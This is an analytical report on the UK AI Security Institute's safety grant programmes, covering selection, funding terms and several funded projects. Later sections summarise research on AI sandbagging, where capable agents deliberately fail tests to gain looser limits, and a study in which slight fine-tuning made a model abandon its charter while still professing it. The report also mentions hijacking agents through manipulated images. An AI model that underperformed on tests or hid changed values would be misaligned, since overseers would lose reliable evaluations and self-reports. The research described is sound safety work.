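The programme's objectives could also change with little warning. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical study of how governments oversee AI, points out that ministers created AISI without legislation and that its mandate shifted twice in 15 months. The second shift came when AISI changed its name on 14 February 2025, nine days after the projects were due to start. AISI had planned to make its final funding decisions by mid-January, so it probably chose the projects under its earlier, broader mandate.

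### What AISI chose

AISI sorted the 20 projects into seven overlapping areas. The grouping below is slightly different and puts each project in one place.

| Subject | Projects | Lead organisations and partners |
|---|---|---|
| Particular sectors: health, law, finance, transport, high-hazard industry | 5 | Newton's Tree; Ulster; Edinburgh; Coventry; Health and Safety Executive with Emlyn Square |
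| How AI agents compete and cooperate | 3 | Edinburgh; Leeds; King's College London |
| Workers and public services | 3 | Queen Mary; King's College London with two companies; Cambridge with Anglia Ruskin |
| False information | 2 | Alan Turing Institute; Oxford with McGill and Mila |
| Privacy | 2 | Glasgow with Edinburgh; Southampton with University College London and Queensland University of Technology |
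| Security and testing of AI software | 2 | Oxford; Imperial College London |
| Incidents and accountability | 2 | Nottingham; East Anglia with Sussex |
| AI decision-making | 1 | Oxford |

Universities led 17 of the 20 projects, although AISI had also invited companies, charities and public bodies. Oxford led three. Only two projects had a foreign university as a partner, one in Canada and one in Australia.

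Five of the projects show how varied the work is. Carl Macrae, a professor of organisational behaviour and psychology at Nottingham, proposed ways of investigating AI failures and learning from them. He had already argued in *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* that AI governance should learn from air crash investigators. His examples of what can go wrong include a biased diagnostic system that affects the care of many patients, and a hidden weakness in the perception systems of self-driving vehicles. In both cases, the same fault can recur wherever the system is used, much as a faulty part can affect every aircraft of the same type. Aviation has specialist investigators who look for the cause of a crash and share the lessons with other airlines, but a hospital that discovers a fault in its AI may have nobody to tell except the supplier.

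Macrae was clearly working on this before the programme existed. The grant could still add something, because working out the procedures of an investigation system is a separate task from arguing for one.

At Queen Mary University of London, Gina Neff leads a project on how workers can spot and respond to AI risks in their workplaces. The project has hired Claudine Tinsman, who had recently finished a doctorate in cyber security at Oxford. According to her university profile, she is working with union leaders through the Trades Union Congress to design a way of monitoring these risks. The idea is that front-line staff often notice faults first. A nurse or warehouse worker may see an AI system making odd recommendations weeks before the problem shows up in any statistics, but needs to know what to look for and whom to tell.

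Seed grants should lead to appointments like this one, which pays a young researcher with relevant skills from a neighbouring subject to work on AI safety.

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, leads SAFEHAZ, a project on AI in high-hazard environments. AISI wanted governments to take up the results quickly, and a regulator can put a finding into its own guidance without having to persuade anyone else to read the paper. Still, the grant might look odd, because one part of government is paying another to study a subject the regulator would surely have had to consider eventually.

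### The two Oxford projects

Adel Bibi's project with Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi is closer to conventional computer science. It deals with AI agents that can open files, click buttons and run programs on someone's computer.

One related paper shows how hard it is to credit results to a small grant. *MIP against Agent* (2025), on using manipulated images to hijack AI agents, acknowledges a "UK AISI Fast Grant" to Bibi. It first appeared in March 2025, about a month after the grants were due to start, so most of the research was probably already under way. The acknowledgements also list an Austrian science grant, European supercomputer time, a British fellowship and many companies. AISI can fairly claim to have supported one of the researchers, but the paper would very likely exist without its grant.

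The other Oxford project starts from philosophy. Ruth Chang, a professor of jurisprudence, objects to what she calls the trichotomy assumption, that one option must be better than, worse than, or equal to another. She thinks there is a fourth possibility, in which two options are "on a par".

Suppose a university has to choose between a superb teacher and a superb researcher. If the two were exactly equal, one more good paper would make the researcher the better candidate. In practice the committee would probably still be stuck, which suggests that the candidates were not equal. Neither is clearly better either, since each is ahead on something that matters. Chang calls this a hard choice and argues that most AI systems cannot represent it, because they reduce every option to a position in a ranking.

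Her team instead aims to build systems that recognise hard choices and request human input. In recruitment, the software would apply the employer's criteria until it reached two candidates on a par, then prompt the hiring committee to say which values matter most in this case. The answer would shape the decision and the algorithm's later behaviour. According to *The Parity Model*, an article from Oxford's Faculty of Law, the team is also building a prototype app to guide people through hard personal choices. The team includes a roboticist, a logician, an engineer from Dyson and a researcher from Google DeepMind. It is testing the idea on deliberately simple "toy" models, a realistic scope for a year's work.

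The difficult part will be getting software to distinguish a genuinely hard choice from a simple lack of information. If it mistakes missing information for a hard choice, it will constantly interrupt people, and if it fails to recognise a hard choice, it will make value judgements that nobody authorised.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), a philosophical paper on the same problem, makes two other objections to Chang's proposal. The first is that she does not specify which sort of AI she means, although a chatbot that gives advice and an algorithm that steers a car raise different problems. The second is that picking arbitrarily is not always wrong in a hard choice. If it is sometimes fine to toss a coin, a machine doesn't always need to stop and wait for a person, and a self-driving car often can't. The funded project partly meets the first objection, because recruitment and personal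 advice are specific enough to test, but it does not obviously meet the second.

More results may still appear, because twelve-month projects that began in February 2025 ended in early 2026 and academic journals can take a year or more to publish a paper. Researchers also don't always name the grant that paid for their work. Like the Southampton project, for instance, *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) is about how easily AI can work out where someone took a photograph. It cites earlier work by two of the project's leaders, but neither the citations nor the shared subject is enough to show that the grant funded it.

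### Was the call too broad?

The AI Security Institute described the scope of its call as "deliberately broad". Its *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* listed five kinds of general problem, such as how insurers should price AI risks, and ten sectors, from emergency services to food and water. The institute also encouraged researchers to propose problems that were not listed.

The main restriction was that projects could not work by changing the model. A project on false information, for example, could help people recognise trustworthy content even when AI output is unreliable, but it could not train a model to be more accurate. AISI was also less interested in very advanced abilities that might take more than about five years to arrive.

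AISI does not seem to have enforced the restriction very strictly. Chang says that "we need to change AI at the design level", and AISI placed her project under improvements to AI decision theory, which is hard to distinguish from changing the model. The Oxford work on operating systems is also borderline, although AISI had listed AI agents among its topics.

Such a wide call can be criticised for spreading a little money over largely unrelated questions. A study of smart glasses and a study of telecom networks may both be worthwhile, but neither team needs the other's results. A field usually grows because researchers build on or challenge each other's work, and 20 short projects on a dozen topics give them few chances to do so. Besides encouraging relabelling, the breadth must have made the panel's job harder, because there is no obvious way to compare a method for certifying software with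 a training course for union members.

People who worry mainly about losing control of advanced AI would also object that £4 million is a lot of money in a small field, and that most of these projects would do little to reduce that danger even if they succeeded.

The best argument for a broad call is that AISI did not know which questions mattered and was paying to find out. Its stated aims included crowdsourcing ideas about the problems AI would cause, and a narrow call would have produced only ideas AISI already had. Computer scientists are also not the best people to predict how a court or a chemical plant will misuse a new tool. NSF's narrower definition produced a more coherent set of projects, but largely by attracting engineers who already thought in NSF's terms.

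Some of the awards also share a topic. Three teams study how AI agents compete or cooperate, and three study workers and public services. Those teams could usefully compare notes, and AISI's compulsory meetings gave them a reason to.

The argument is related to a longer-running quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics researchers, who have often seen each other's concerns as a distraction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe four ways of handling the tension: open confrontation, disengagement, coexistence in separate compartments, and "critical bridging". They favour the last, which relies on problems that matter to both sides. A broad call at least brings both groups into the same programme, but a sociologist and a software engineer with separate grants may only coexist, even if they attend the same meetings. AISI said it particularly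 valued mixed teams, but it did not require them. It might have done better to keep its wide range of topics and reserve some of the money for teams that combined both kinds of researcher, as Chang's does.

The case for a broad call also depends on what follows it. Without a second step, AISI would have paid for 20 interesting beginnings.

### The second phase and the rest of the money

In May 2024 the AI Safety Institute said it would invite bids for more substantial proposals. When the call opened, it again said it planned larger awards in future rounds.

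No second phase seems to have opened. By about spring 2025, the AI Security Institute was describing the programme's objectives in the past tense and calling the programme the first grant scheme it had delivered, with no mention of another round. *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research* (Werner, 2024), a post for the AI auditing company BABL AI, includes a later update claiming that the government confirmed a second phase of £4 million to £4.5 million in July 2025. No official announcement appears to support this claim. The update also mentions projects on deepfakes in elections, which match none of the 20 titles, so it is not reliable.

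AISI has not given a total for the 20 awards, but each was limited to £200,000, so together they cost at most £4 million. That is 47% of the £8.5 million announced in Seoul, so at least £4.5 million never reached researchers under this programme's name.

Some of the money may have gone into AISI's later funds. The first, the Challenge Fund, opened on 5 March 2025, a month after the systemic projects were due to start and too early to draw on their findings. It had the same £200,000 limit, so it did not offer the larger grants that had been promised, and it concentrated on AISI's security priorities. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that AISI's change of name pushed the concerns of civil society out of its remit. That could help explain why the systemic programme, which had funded work with trade unions, had no successor, but a new government's budget decisions could explain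 it equally well.

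## How the UK's Challenge Fund and Alignment Project choose and pay for projects

In 2025 AISI opened two more funds, the Challenge Fund in March and the Alignment Project in July. Applicants to both first submit a short expression of interest. AISI then gives each shortlisted team a research sponsor, one of its own specialists, who helps the team develop a full proposal.

| | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project, first round |
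|---|---|---|
| Opened | 5 March 2025 | 30 July 2025 |
| Closed | 1 August 2025 | 10 September 2025 |
| Money announced at launch | £5 million | £15 million |
| Size of each award | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million, possibly more |
| Who could apply | Universities and non-profit organisations in any country | The same, plus companies |
| Planned wait for a first answer | Up to 12 weeks after applying | One week after the deadline |
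| Planned wait for a final decision | Up to 12 weeks after the full proposal | Three to five weeks after the full proposal |

### The Challenge Fund

The UK government launched the Challenge Fund with a press release, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. It wanted research on preventing the misuse of AI, protecting systems such as energy grids and financial markets, and keeping people in control of AI systems that act on their own. The fund's £5 million would cover 25 projects at the maximum award or 100 at the minimum.

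The government said it would announce successful projects within 12 weeks, but the rules of the AI Security Institute (AISI) made that unlikely. In the official listing, *AISI Challenge Fund*, AISI gave itself up to 12 weeks to answer an expression of interest and up to 12 more to decide on a full proposal. It expected the work with a sponsor to take another four to six weeks, so a successful team could wait nearly seven months, a long time for a researcher whose contract is about to end.

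The AI Security Institute (AISI) at first planned to pay Challenge Fund grants at the end of a project, after approving the final report, though it would consider some earlier payments. A small charity may not have enough in reserve to cover salaries until then, although a large university can usually wait for £200,000. Three months after the launch, AISI switched to monthly payments after hearing from potential applicants, according to its *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. The applicants had also found the budget rules confusing.

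No applicant to either fund seems to have published an independent account, so this summary of complaints is the nearest substitute. AISI wrote it to announce improvements, so it mentioned problems it had dealt with. Researchers who decided not to apply after reading the terms probably didn't send in comments.

By June 2025 the fund had received more than a hundred applications. It closed on 1 August, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for public contracts. The notice lists no winners, and AISI does not seem to have published a list elsewhere. This is odd, because AISI named the winners of both the systemic grants and the Alignment Project. Some of the security research may be sensitive, or AISI may have made few awards.

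AISI's director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that the institute's programmes for outside researchers had attracted thousands of proposals, but that total covers several programmes. Without a list of awards, outsiders can't tell which projects the £5 million funded, or whether AISI spent it.

### One team's application to the Alignment Project

AISI has published much more about the Alignment Project. Suppose a statistics lecturer at a British university wants to study whether AI models hide their abilities during safety tests. She wants to hire a postdoctoral researcher for a year and involve one of her doctoral students.

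She first confirms that her university is eligible and that she has the authority to apply on its behalf, then fills in the expression of interest. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows 500 words for the problem and her solution, 500 for what she will produce and when, and 200 for the budget. She also lists her team's five most relevant pieces of earlier work. The form is much shorter than NSF's fifteen-page proposal, but she has only six weeks to complete it, most of them in August, when many academics are away.

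AISI checks that the application is eligible and passes it to the research sponsors, who judge it against five criteria. The list below condenses them from the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*:

- **Relevance:** the research contributes to alignment or to the control of AI systems, and the team understands the problem it wants to solve.
- **Feasibility:** the method is clear, and the team can realistically finish on time and within its budget.
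- **Innovation:** the project does more than make small improvements to existing work.
- **Actionability:** the project will produce something tangible, and the team knows how the results could reach people who would use them.
- **Capacity:** the team has the expertise and track record to do the work, and its budget is reasonable.

A proposal must pass all five criteria, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). A brilliant idea therefore can't make up for a poor plan, as it could if reviewers added up scores. This reduces the risk of funding a project that the team can't finish or that nobody needs.

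The rule may disadvantage early theoretical work, since a mathematician may not know for years whether anyone can use a new theorem. However, AISI told applicants that it had no preference between theory and experiments, or between quick and long-term results. The rule's effect depends largely on how generously reviewers interpret "actionable", and AISI does not say in its guidance how good a proposal has to be to pass.

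None of the five criteria covers whether the work would happen without the grant. Unlike the Challenge Fund, the Alignment Project asked applicants only to explain briefly why their organisation needed the money. Our lecturer could probably do that even if she had another grant that covered some of the work.

AISI assigns each shortlisted applicant a sponsor who knows the subject. The two have about four weeks to work on the full proposal, and they agree how often to meet. The sponsor may help narrow the question, improve the method, plan for likely problems and adjust the budget. For example, if the applicant proposed to test ten AI models, the sponsor might suggest that three would be enough. The sponsor also checks the final version before the applicant submits it.

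This help probably benefits newcomers most. A good statistician may not know which questions alignment researchers have already answered, and can find out quickly by talking with a specialist over a month. But a sponsor can also teach an applicant to describe her existing work in AISI's vocabulary, which would make relabelling harder to detect. Proposals may also become more alike if the same few specialists advise on all of them.

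A panel of experts then assesses the full proposal and makes a recommendation, and a selection board makes the decision. The programme's other funders may score proposals by their own criteria.

### Why sponsors stay off the final panel

AISI keeps sponsors off the final panel to avoid what it calls "advocacy bias". A sponsor who has spent a month improving a proposal will tend to want it to win. The other panel members might also defer to the sponsor as the person who knows the proposal best, which would favour teams with persuasive sponsors. AISI also doesn't let sponsors tell applicants the result.

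This is a sensible precaution, but it covers only the last step. Sponsors also review the expressions of interest, and most unsuccessful applicants fail there. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

| Step | Remaining | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions of interest | More than 800 | – |
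| Shortlist, after the sponsors' review | 101 | Under 13% of applications |
| Awards, after the panel and selection board | 60 | About 59% of the shortlist |

At most 7.5% of applications to the Alignment Project succeeded, which is close to the rate for the systemic grants. About 95% of the Alignment Project's rejections came at the first review, but the outside reviewers who drew up the shortlist for the systemic grants let through a much larger share of applications.

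The new arrangement saved applicants work, because most of those rejected had written only a short form. Shortlisted teams had a better than even chance of funding. AISI's specialists also know more about alignment than many outside reviewers would.

Screening applications before the panel sees them gives AISI's own opinions more weight than the phrase "independent panel" suggests. If the sponsors think an approach is hopeless, the panel will probably never see it. AISI could check for this in a future programme by sending the panel a small random sample of the applications rejected at screening and seeing how many it would have funded.

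The sponsors also had little time to read the applications. Applications closed just before midnight on Wednesday 10 September, and AISI planned to announce the shortlist on 17 September. Researchers usually apply close to a deadline, so the sponsors would have had about five working days to read most of them.

If reading a form and looking up the team's earlier work takes 15 minutes, 800 forms take 200 hours. Ten people could do that in 20 hours each, so the timetable was plausible. But it left little room for second opinions or discussing unusual ideas, which are the hardest to judge quickly. AISI set the timetable before it knew how many people would apply, and the review may have taken longer than planned.

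### The agreement and the money

If the lecturer wins, her university receives a funding agreement from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), to which AISI belongs. AISI's guidance is inconsistent about whether the university has one week or two to sign. The project should then start within about two more weeks, though AISI said it would try to accommodate later starts. AISI does not normally negotiate the terms. The agreement covers only projects that DSIT itself funds, and DSIT warns that its partners may use different agreements.

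The programme pays all eligible costs, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*. Suppose the lecturer's budget includes £80,000 for salaries. Her university can claim another 20% of that, or £16,000, for overheads such as offices and administration, without justifying the figure. If she also needs £20,000 for software and data and £4,000 for travel, the total is £120,000. A university with higher overheads can claim more, but the institute will check its calculations.

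AISI pays monthly in arrears, so the university spends the money first and gets it back after reporting on its progress. The lecturer's project costs an average of £10,000 a month, so her university has to advance one or two months' costs at a time. Under the Challenge Fund's original terms, it might have had to advance the full £120,000.

Payment in arrears protects taxpayers, because it is easier to withhold money than to recover it from someone who has misspent it. Waiting for payment is a minor inconvenience for a university but can be a serious one for a new charity with two employees. In exceptional cases AISI will consider one payment in advance. The budget can't include a reserve for unexpected costs, and a team that runs short has to ask for more money with no guarantee of getting it.

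AISI adjusts its monitoring to the size and length of the project, but the monitoring typically includes a monthly call with the research sponsor. The sponsor already understands the work and can spot problems early. But a sponsor who helped design the plan may be slow to admit that it was bad.

The agreement is with the university, so it ends if the lecturer moves to another one. This matters more to junior academics, who change jobs often, than to established professors. If the lecturer's team can't finish the project, the funders hold a review and may stop paying or ask for some of the money back.

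At the end of the project, the lecturer submits a report on her findings and their impact, along with any papers, code or other outputs she promised. AISI's staff check that the project has achieved the agreed outcomes. Unlike NSF, AISI does not commit in its guidance to publishing anything from these reports. Publishing at least a summary would help other researchers, especially when a method has failed and the team sees no point in writing a paper about it.

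### Who owns the results

The AI Security Institute (AISI) lets grant recipients keep the intellectual property they create. In return, the Alignment Project gets a free, worldwide licence to use it and to let others use it. If the lecturer invents a better test for hidden abilities, AISI could use it at once and could presumably pass it to other governments.

The programme's funders include AI companies, and the licence seems broad enough to let them use the test without paying her university. That may be good for safety, since a test does the most good if every developer adopts it, but it is less attractive to a university or start-up that hopes to sell the test.

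The rules on publication are vaguer. AISI told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the project and its funder, and advised those who expected to publish to check with their sponsors. The systemic grants had a clearer rule, in favour of sharing. Most ordinary research grants will probably involve no special restrictions, but academics would want to confirm this before applying, because their teams' careers depend on publishing.

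### Who can take part

In some respects the Alignment Project is unusually open. Researchers of any nationality can apply from any country, as long as they pass financial and legal checks. For example, a foreign doctoral graduate on a temporary visa at an American university could lead an application, but could not lead a project under AI Forge. A university can submit any number of different proposals. Winners can also get cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services and other providers, which let a small team run experiments that its university could not afford.

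In its official listing, the AI Security Institute (AISI) also welcomed people "just beginning to explore" alignment. But when asked whether career changers with little research experience could apply, it replied that approval was less likely without evidence of relevant work. An experienced economist can point to publications, while a software engineer who wants to become a researcher may have no research to show. The fund is therefore better suited to attracting established scientists from other subjects than to helping people start research careers.

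Most British doctoral students cannot lead a project, because the lead applicant must have an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant and most of these students receive a stipend instead. They can still join a project, and the grant can pay for their work on it, but not for a complete four-year doctorate. If a student leads a shortlisted application, AISI asks the team to put an employee in charge. Who can lead therefore depends more on national employment practice than on ability. Many Dutch doctoral students, for example, could lead because they are university employees.

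The grant can't pay for training either. AISI says teams should already have the skills they need, which is reasonable if the aim is to get results quickly but awkward for a programme that wants researchers from new fields. A postdoctoral researcher working for a statistician, for example, might benefit a great deal from a two-week course on language models. The researcher can learn on the job, but the university has to pay for the course.

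Short projects also make it hard to bring in new people. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded itself, and six to 24 months for the programme in general. Recruiting a postdoctoral researcher can take several months, and few people will move to another city for a six-month job. When applicants raised this problem at AISI's webinar in August 2025, AISI replied that they could include recruitment time in their plans and that it would not reject a strong proposal for that reason alone. Even so, a team that already employs a suitable researcher has an advantage.

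Under British subsidy law, an enterprise may be ineligible for a grant if it has received more than £315,000 in certain government grants over the previous three financial years. An enterprise is any organisation that sells goods or services on a market, so the rule generally doesn't affect universities and charities. A research group that sells AI models might count as one, even if it thinks of itself as a laboratory. Companies can instead seek investment from the programme's private partners, who take a share of the business in return.

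Independent researchers can also apply, even alone or in pairs. AISI decides case by case whether to match them with an organisation that receives and manages the money for them. This helps because the grant can't pay the costs of setting up a new organisation. It is unclear how this arrangement fits with the rule on employment contracts, including whether the host organisation must hire the researcher.

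The roughly 700 teams that failed at the first stage received no individual feedback. Writing detailed comments would have taken weeks, but the sponsors had already judged each application against five criteria, so AISI could easily have told each team which ones it had failed. A statistician who learned that her idea was relevant but her plan was too vague might have stayed interested in alignment and tried another funder. AISI invited unsuccessful teams to revise their proposals for a later round, but a round in 2026 now looks unlikely.

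## What the Alignment Project funded and who paid for it

The Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By the time AISI named the first 60 winners in February 2026, new partners had brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the extra £12 million.

Sixteen organisations now back the fund, according to the AI Security Institute, which is one of them.

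| | Backers at the launch | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | AISI; UKRI; the research agency ARIA; Canadian AI Safety Institute | Australian AI Safety Institute |
| Technology companies | Amazon Web Services; Anthropic | OpenAI; Microsoft |
| Philanthropies, investors and research organisations | CIFAR; Schmidt Sciences; Halcyon Futures; Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund; Sympatico Ventures; Renaissance Philanthropy |

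The British announcements give a sum only for OpenAI's contribution, so it is unclear how much of the fund is public money. Some of the support is not cash. *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reported that Amazon Web Services and Anthropic would provide computing resources.

The fund is large by the standards of private giving. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, the biggest philanthropic funder in the field (and Transformer's own main funder), gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its gift, the Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million, three times as much. This comparison slightly favours the Alignment Project, because Open Philanthropy gives every year and the Alignment Project has held only one round. The AI companies' own fund is smaller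 still. The *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, lists 11 winners that shared just over $5 million.

In 2024, ARIA committed £59 million to a single programme called Safeguarded AI, more than twice the Alignment Project's total. AI companies also employ their own alignment researchers, but they don't generally publish how much they spend on them.

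### Was the £27 million available or awarded?

In February the UK government and the AI Security Institute (AISI) both described the £27 million as "available", which meant some of it could have been left for a second round. By August AISI was reporting on the project's website that it had awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects in the first round.

OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would fund more of the proposals that reviewers had already approved in the current round. AISI had called the February winners its "first" 60. The most likely explanation is that AISI had £27 million to spend in February, used the late gifts to add a few projects from the same pool of applicants, and had committed all of the money by August.

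If the £27 million was shared among the 60 winners, the average grant was about £450,000, or slightly less if the money also covered several extra projects. If they had shared only the £15 million announced at the launch, the average would have been £250,000. The higher figure is the better estimate, although the £27 million may include computing credits and running costs. Individual grants vary a good deal. Two of the Canadian winners each received C$165,000 (roughly £90,000) for a year, according to their research institute, Amii (2026).

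### Alignment questions for other disciplines

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built its research agenda around two problems: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. It then restated these as questions for particular disciplines. AISI's *Our priority research areas* advises readers to skip to their own field, so a mathematician or economist can find out whether she has something to offer without reading the whole alignment literature.

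In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, a post on LessWrong, AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. The four projects below are examples of what this approach produces. Stanford's department of management science and engineering announced two of them in *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

| Field | The alignment question in that field's terms | Project |
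|---|---|---|
| Economics | How can you get someone to act in your interest when you don't know what they want or what they can do? | Dirk Bergemann (Yale) and Stephen Morris (MIT) |
| Physics | Where will a complicated moving system end up? | Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli (Stanford) |
| Statistics | What data would an AI agent need to reflect people's honest preferences? | John Duchi, Ramesh Johari and Ben Van Roy (Stanford) |
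| Mathematical modelling | How can a training process produce a system that poses catastrophic risk? | Ben Van Roy (Stanford) |

This is a better invitation than the one in 2015, which left some applicants unsure which research was eligible. It also makes relabelling easier, because AISI has already done the translation for applicants. The agenda covers some fields in more detail than others, which AISI admits largely reflects what its staff and collaborators happen to have worked on. Researchers in the less detailed fields may wrongly conclude that AISI is less interested in them.

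Applicants came from 42 countries, and the winners work in eight. According to AISI, the winners' fields include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Most of the publicised projects are at universities, but at least two are at non-profits, LawZero and Arcadia Impact.

### The economics project

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who know things you don't and have their own aims. An auctioneer, for example, doesn't know what a painting is worth to each bidder, but can choose rules that make it sensible for them to bid honestly. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies this approach to AI systems whose preferences and abilities are unknown.

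The theory depends on the fact that a capable AI system can deliberately fail a test to appear weak, which researchers call sandbagging, but a weak system can't pass a test that is beyond it. Standard mechanism design often assumes that anyone can pretend to be anyone else. Bergemann and colleagues work out which behaviour a designer can bring about when AI systems can only pretend to be weaker than they are, and also act for themselves instead of just reporting information.

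Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to order stock. If the right order is θ boxes and the agent orders *a*, the shop's loss is (*a* − θ)². The agent has a bias *b*, so its preferred order is θ + *b*. If the shop needs 10 boxes, an agent with a bias of 2 orders 12, and the loss is 4. With a bias of 4, the loss would be 16. The shop can test the agent before deciding which orders to permit, but it knows neither the agent's bias nor how capable it is.

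The value of the test depends on how ability and bias are related. If more capable agents are less biased, the shop can give wide freedom to those that pass difficult tests, because weak agents can't pass and capable ones have no reason to fail on purpose. The shop then does as well as if it had known each agent's ability and bias from the start.

If more capable agents are more biased, the shop would want to restrict the ones that do best on its tests. A capable agent would then fail on purpose to get looser rules. Testing would become useless, and the shop could do no better than permit the same orders for every agent. This result is uncomfortable because leading AI companies also use ability tests to decide how to release a model. Theory can't show which of the two cases describes real models.

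The paper also considers a weak AI system that supervises a stronger one. The weak system can't tell what the right action is, and may be biased itself. Bergemann and colleagues show that a designer can get the ideal outcome by carefully limiting which reward schedules the supervisor can choose. But they assume that the supervisor can see how the stronger system is biased, perhaps by reading its written reasoning. Making such biases visible is a large part of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve.

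The theory also depends on AI systems behaving as if they had fairly stable preferences. Bergemann and colleagues argue that commercial pressure will push systems towards such behaviour. They call their examples deliberately stylised and hope the paper will lead to experiments.

The three economists thank the Alignment Project for its support and label the paper, dated 2 September 2026, preliminary. It appeared about six months after the awards, which is quick for economic theory. AISI had said the project would cover how an AI system adapts to its user over time and what happens when designers can choose what the system remembers. None of the paper's five examples deals with these topics, so more work will presumably follow.

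At least one other paper, *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026), had cited it by October. That paper also cites a 2025 working paper, *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. Theorists were evidently moving towards this subject before AISI made its awards, so the grant may have done more to speed up the work than to start it. Still, Bergemann and Morris are well known in their field, and younger economists may follow them.

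### The training project

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, often billions of numbers, to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. An optimiser is the procedure that makes these adjustments. A common type works like a ball rolling downhill with friction, which eventually settles in a valley, though it is hard to predict which one.

Silverstein and her colleague G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), which works more like a snowball that gets heavier as it goes down. There is no friction, so its energy stays the same and it slows down only because it gains mass. In the simplest version the mass is

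*m* = (*F* − *F*₀)^(−η),

where *F* is the current loss, *F*₀ is a guess at the lowest possible loss, and η is a setting that the researcher chooses. Energy is ½*mv*², so if η is 2, the speed *v* is proportional to *F* − *F*₀. When the model gets twice as close to the lowest loss, it moves half as fast, and it therefore spends most of its time near good solutions. If the motion is also chaotic enough, there is a formula for how likely the model is to be at any point:

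*p* ∝ (*F* − *F*₀)^(−η*d*/2),

where *d* is the number of dimensions in which it can move. Ordinary optimisers come with no such formula.

ECD had done well in some scientific applications but poorly on transformers, the design behind today's language models. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) explained why in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*. A transformer decides which earlier words matter by comparing two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Rotating both sets together leaves every comparison unchanged. As in physics, this symmetry keeps a quantity constant, here a form of angular momentum. Some of ECD's fixed supply of energy can then go into rotation that doesn't reduce the loss, and the motion also becomes less chaotic.

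Their remedy is to add random numbers that training doesn't adjust, so that rotating the queries and keys does make a difference. With this change, ECD was competitive with SOAP, a leading conventional optimiser, on a model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Silverstein and colleagues dated that paper 2 February 2026, less than three weeks before AISI announced the awards, and they credit other funders, so the work was not a result of the grant. The grant will fund a new project that extends it by testing ECD and the remedy on larger models, which costs more than most university groups can afford.

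The connection with alignment is the weakest part. AISI hopes that predictable training will make it possible to steer a model towards "more complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones". But the formula above depends only on the loss. An honest model and a model that merely behaves well during training could have the same loss, and the formula would then favour neither. Silverstein and Ganguli will need some other way to tell the two apart before they can steer training towards the honest one.

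A better optimiser could also help developers build more powerful AI faster. The February paper opens by presenting this as a benefit. NSF's 2023 programme refused to fund projects that would make a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance, so its reviewers might have hesitated to fund this project.

### LawZero's Scientist AI

LawZero is a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. It aims to build a system that explains and predicts without having goals of its own.

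The first part of the project concerns what the system learns from the web. A model that learns to imitate human writing also learns from people who were lying or joking, so LawZero wants to track where each statement came from and how far to trust it. For example, if a campaign leaflet claims that crime has doubled, a system that reads the claim together with its source can learn that the leaflet made the claim without concluding that it is true.

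The second part has two components, one that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the argument. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning that it should evaluate claims without trying to influence events. This would make it less likely to deceive anyone.

Readable messages may still mislead people, however, because two components that train together could come to use ordinary words in ways that a human reader would miss. Customers also want AI systems that do things for them, and a developer could turn a very good predictor into an agent by asking it which action would work best and then carrying out that action. LawZero's supporters would reply that a trustworthy predictor could also act as a check on other companies' agents. AISI's announcement gives no details of how the team will test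 any of this.

Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says will guide the fund's direction and research focus. A panel and a selection board choose the projects, and AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. Bengio's ideas are important enough for an alignment fund to reasonably support them. But AISI didn't mention his advisory role when it announced the award, and a sentence explaining how it had handled the conflict would have been enough.

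### A result that AI companies may not like

The clearest experimental result so far comes from Arcadia Impact. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined alignment midtraining, a popular idea for making models behave well in situations their developers didn't foresee. Developers can show a model only a limited number of examples of good behaviour, so they first have it read many documents about how it should behave, hoping it will absorb the principles and apply them elsewhere.

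The team invented a trading company in which an AI dispatcher chooses a ship for each voyage. Some models read documents about dispatchers who followed a charter of rules, and others read about dispatchers who maximised profit. The team then trained the models on 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the approaches conflicted.

At first midtraining seemed to work, since the model trained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time. The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher put profit first. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite having been trained on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about it. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so a developer who relied on asking the model about its values would not have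 noticed the change.

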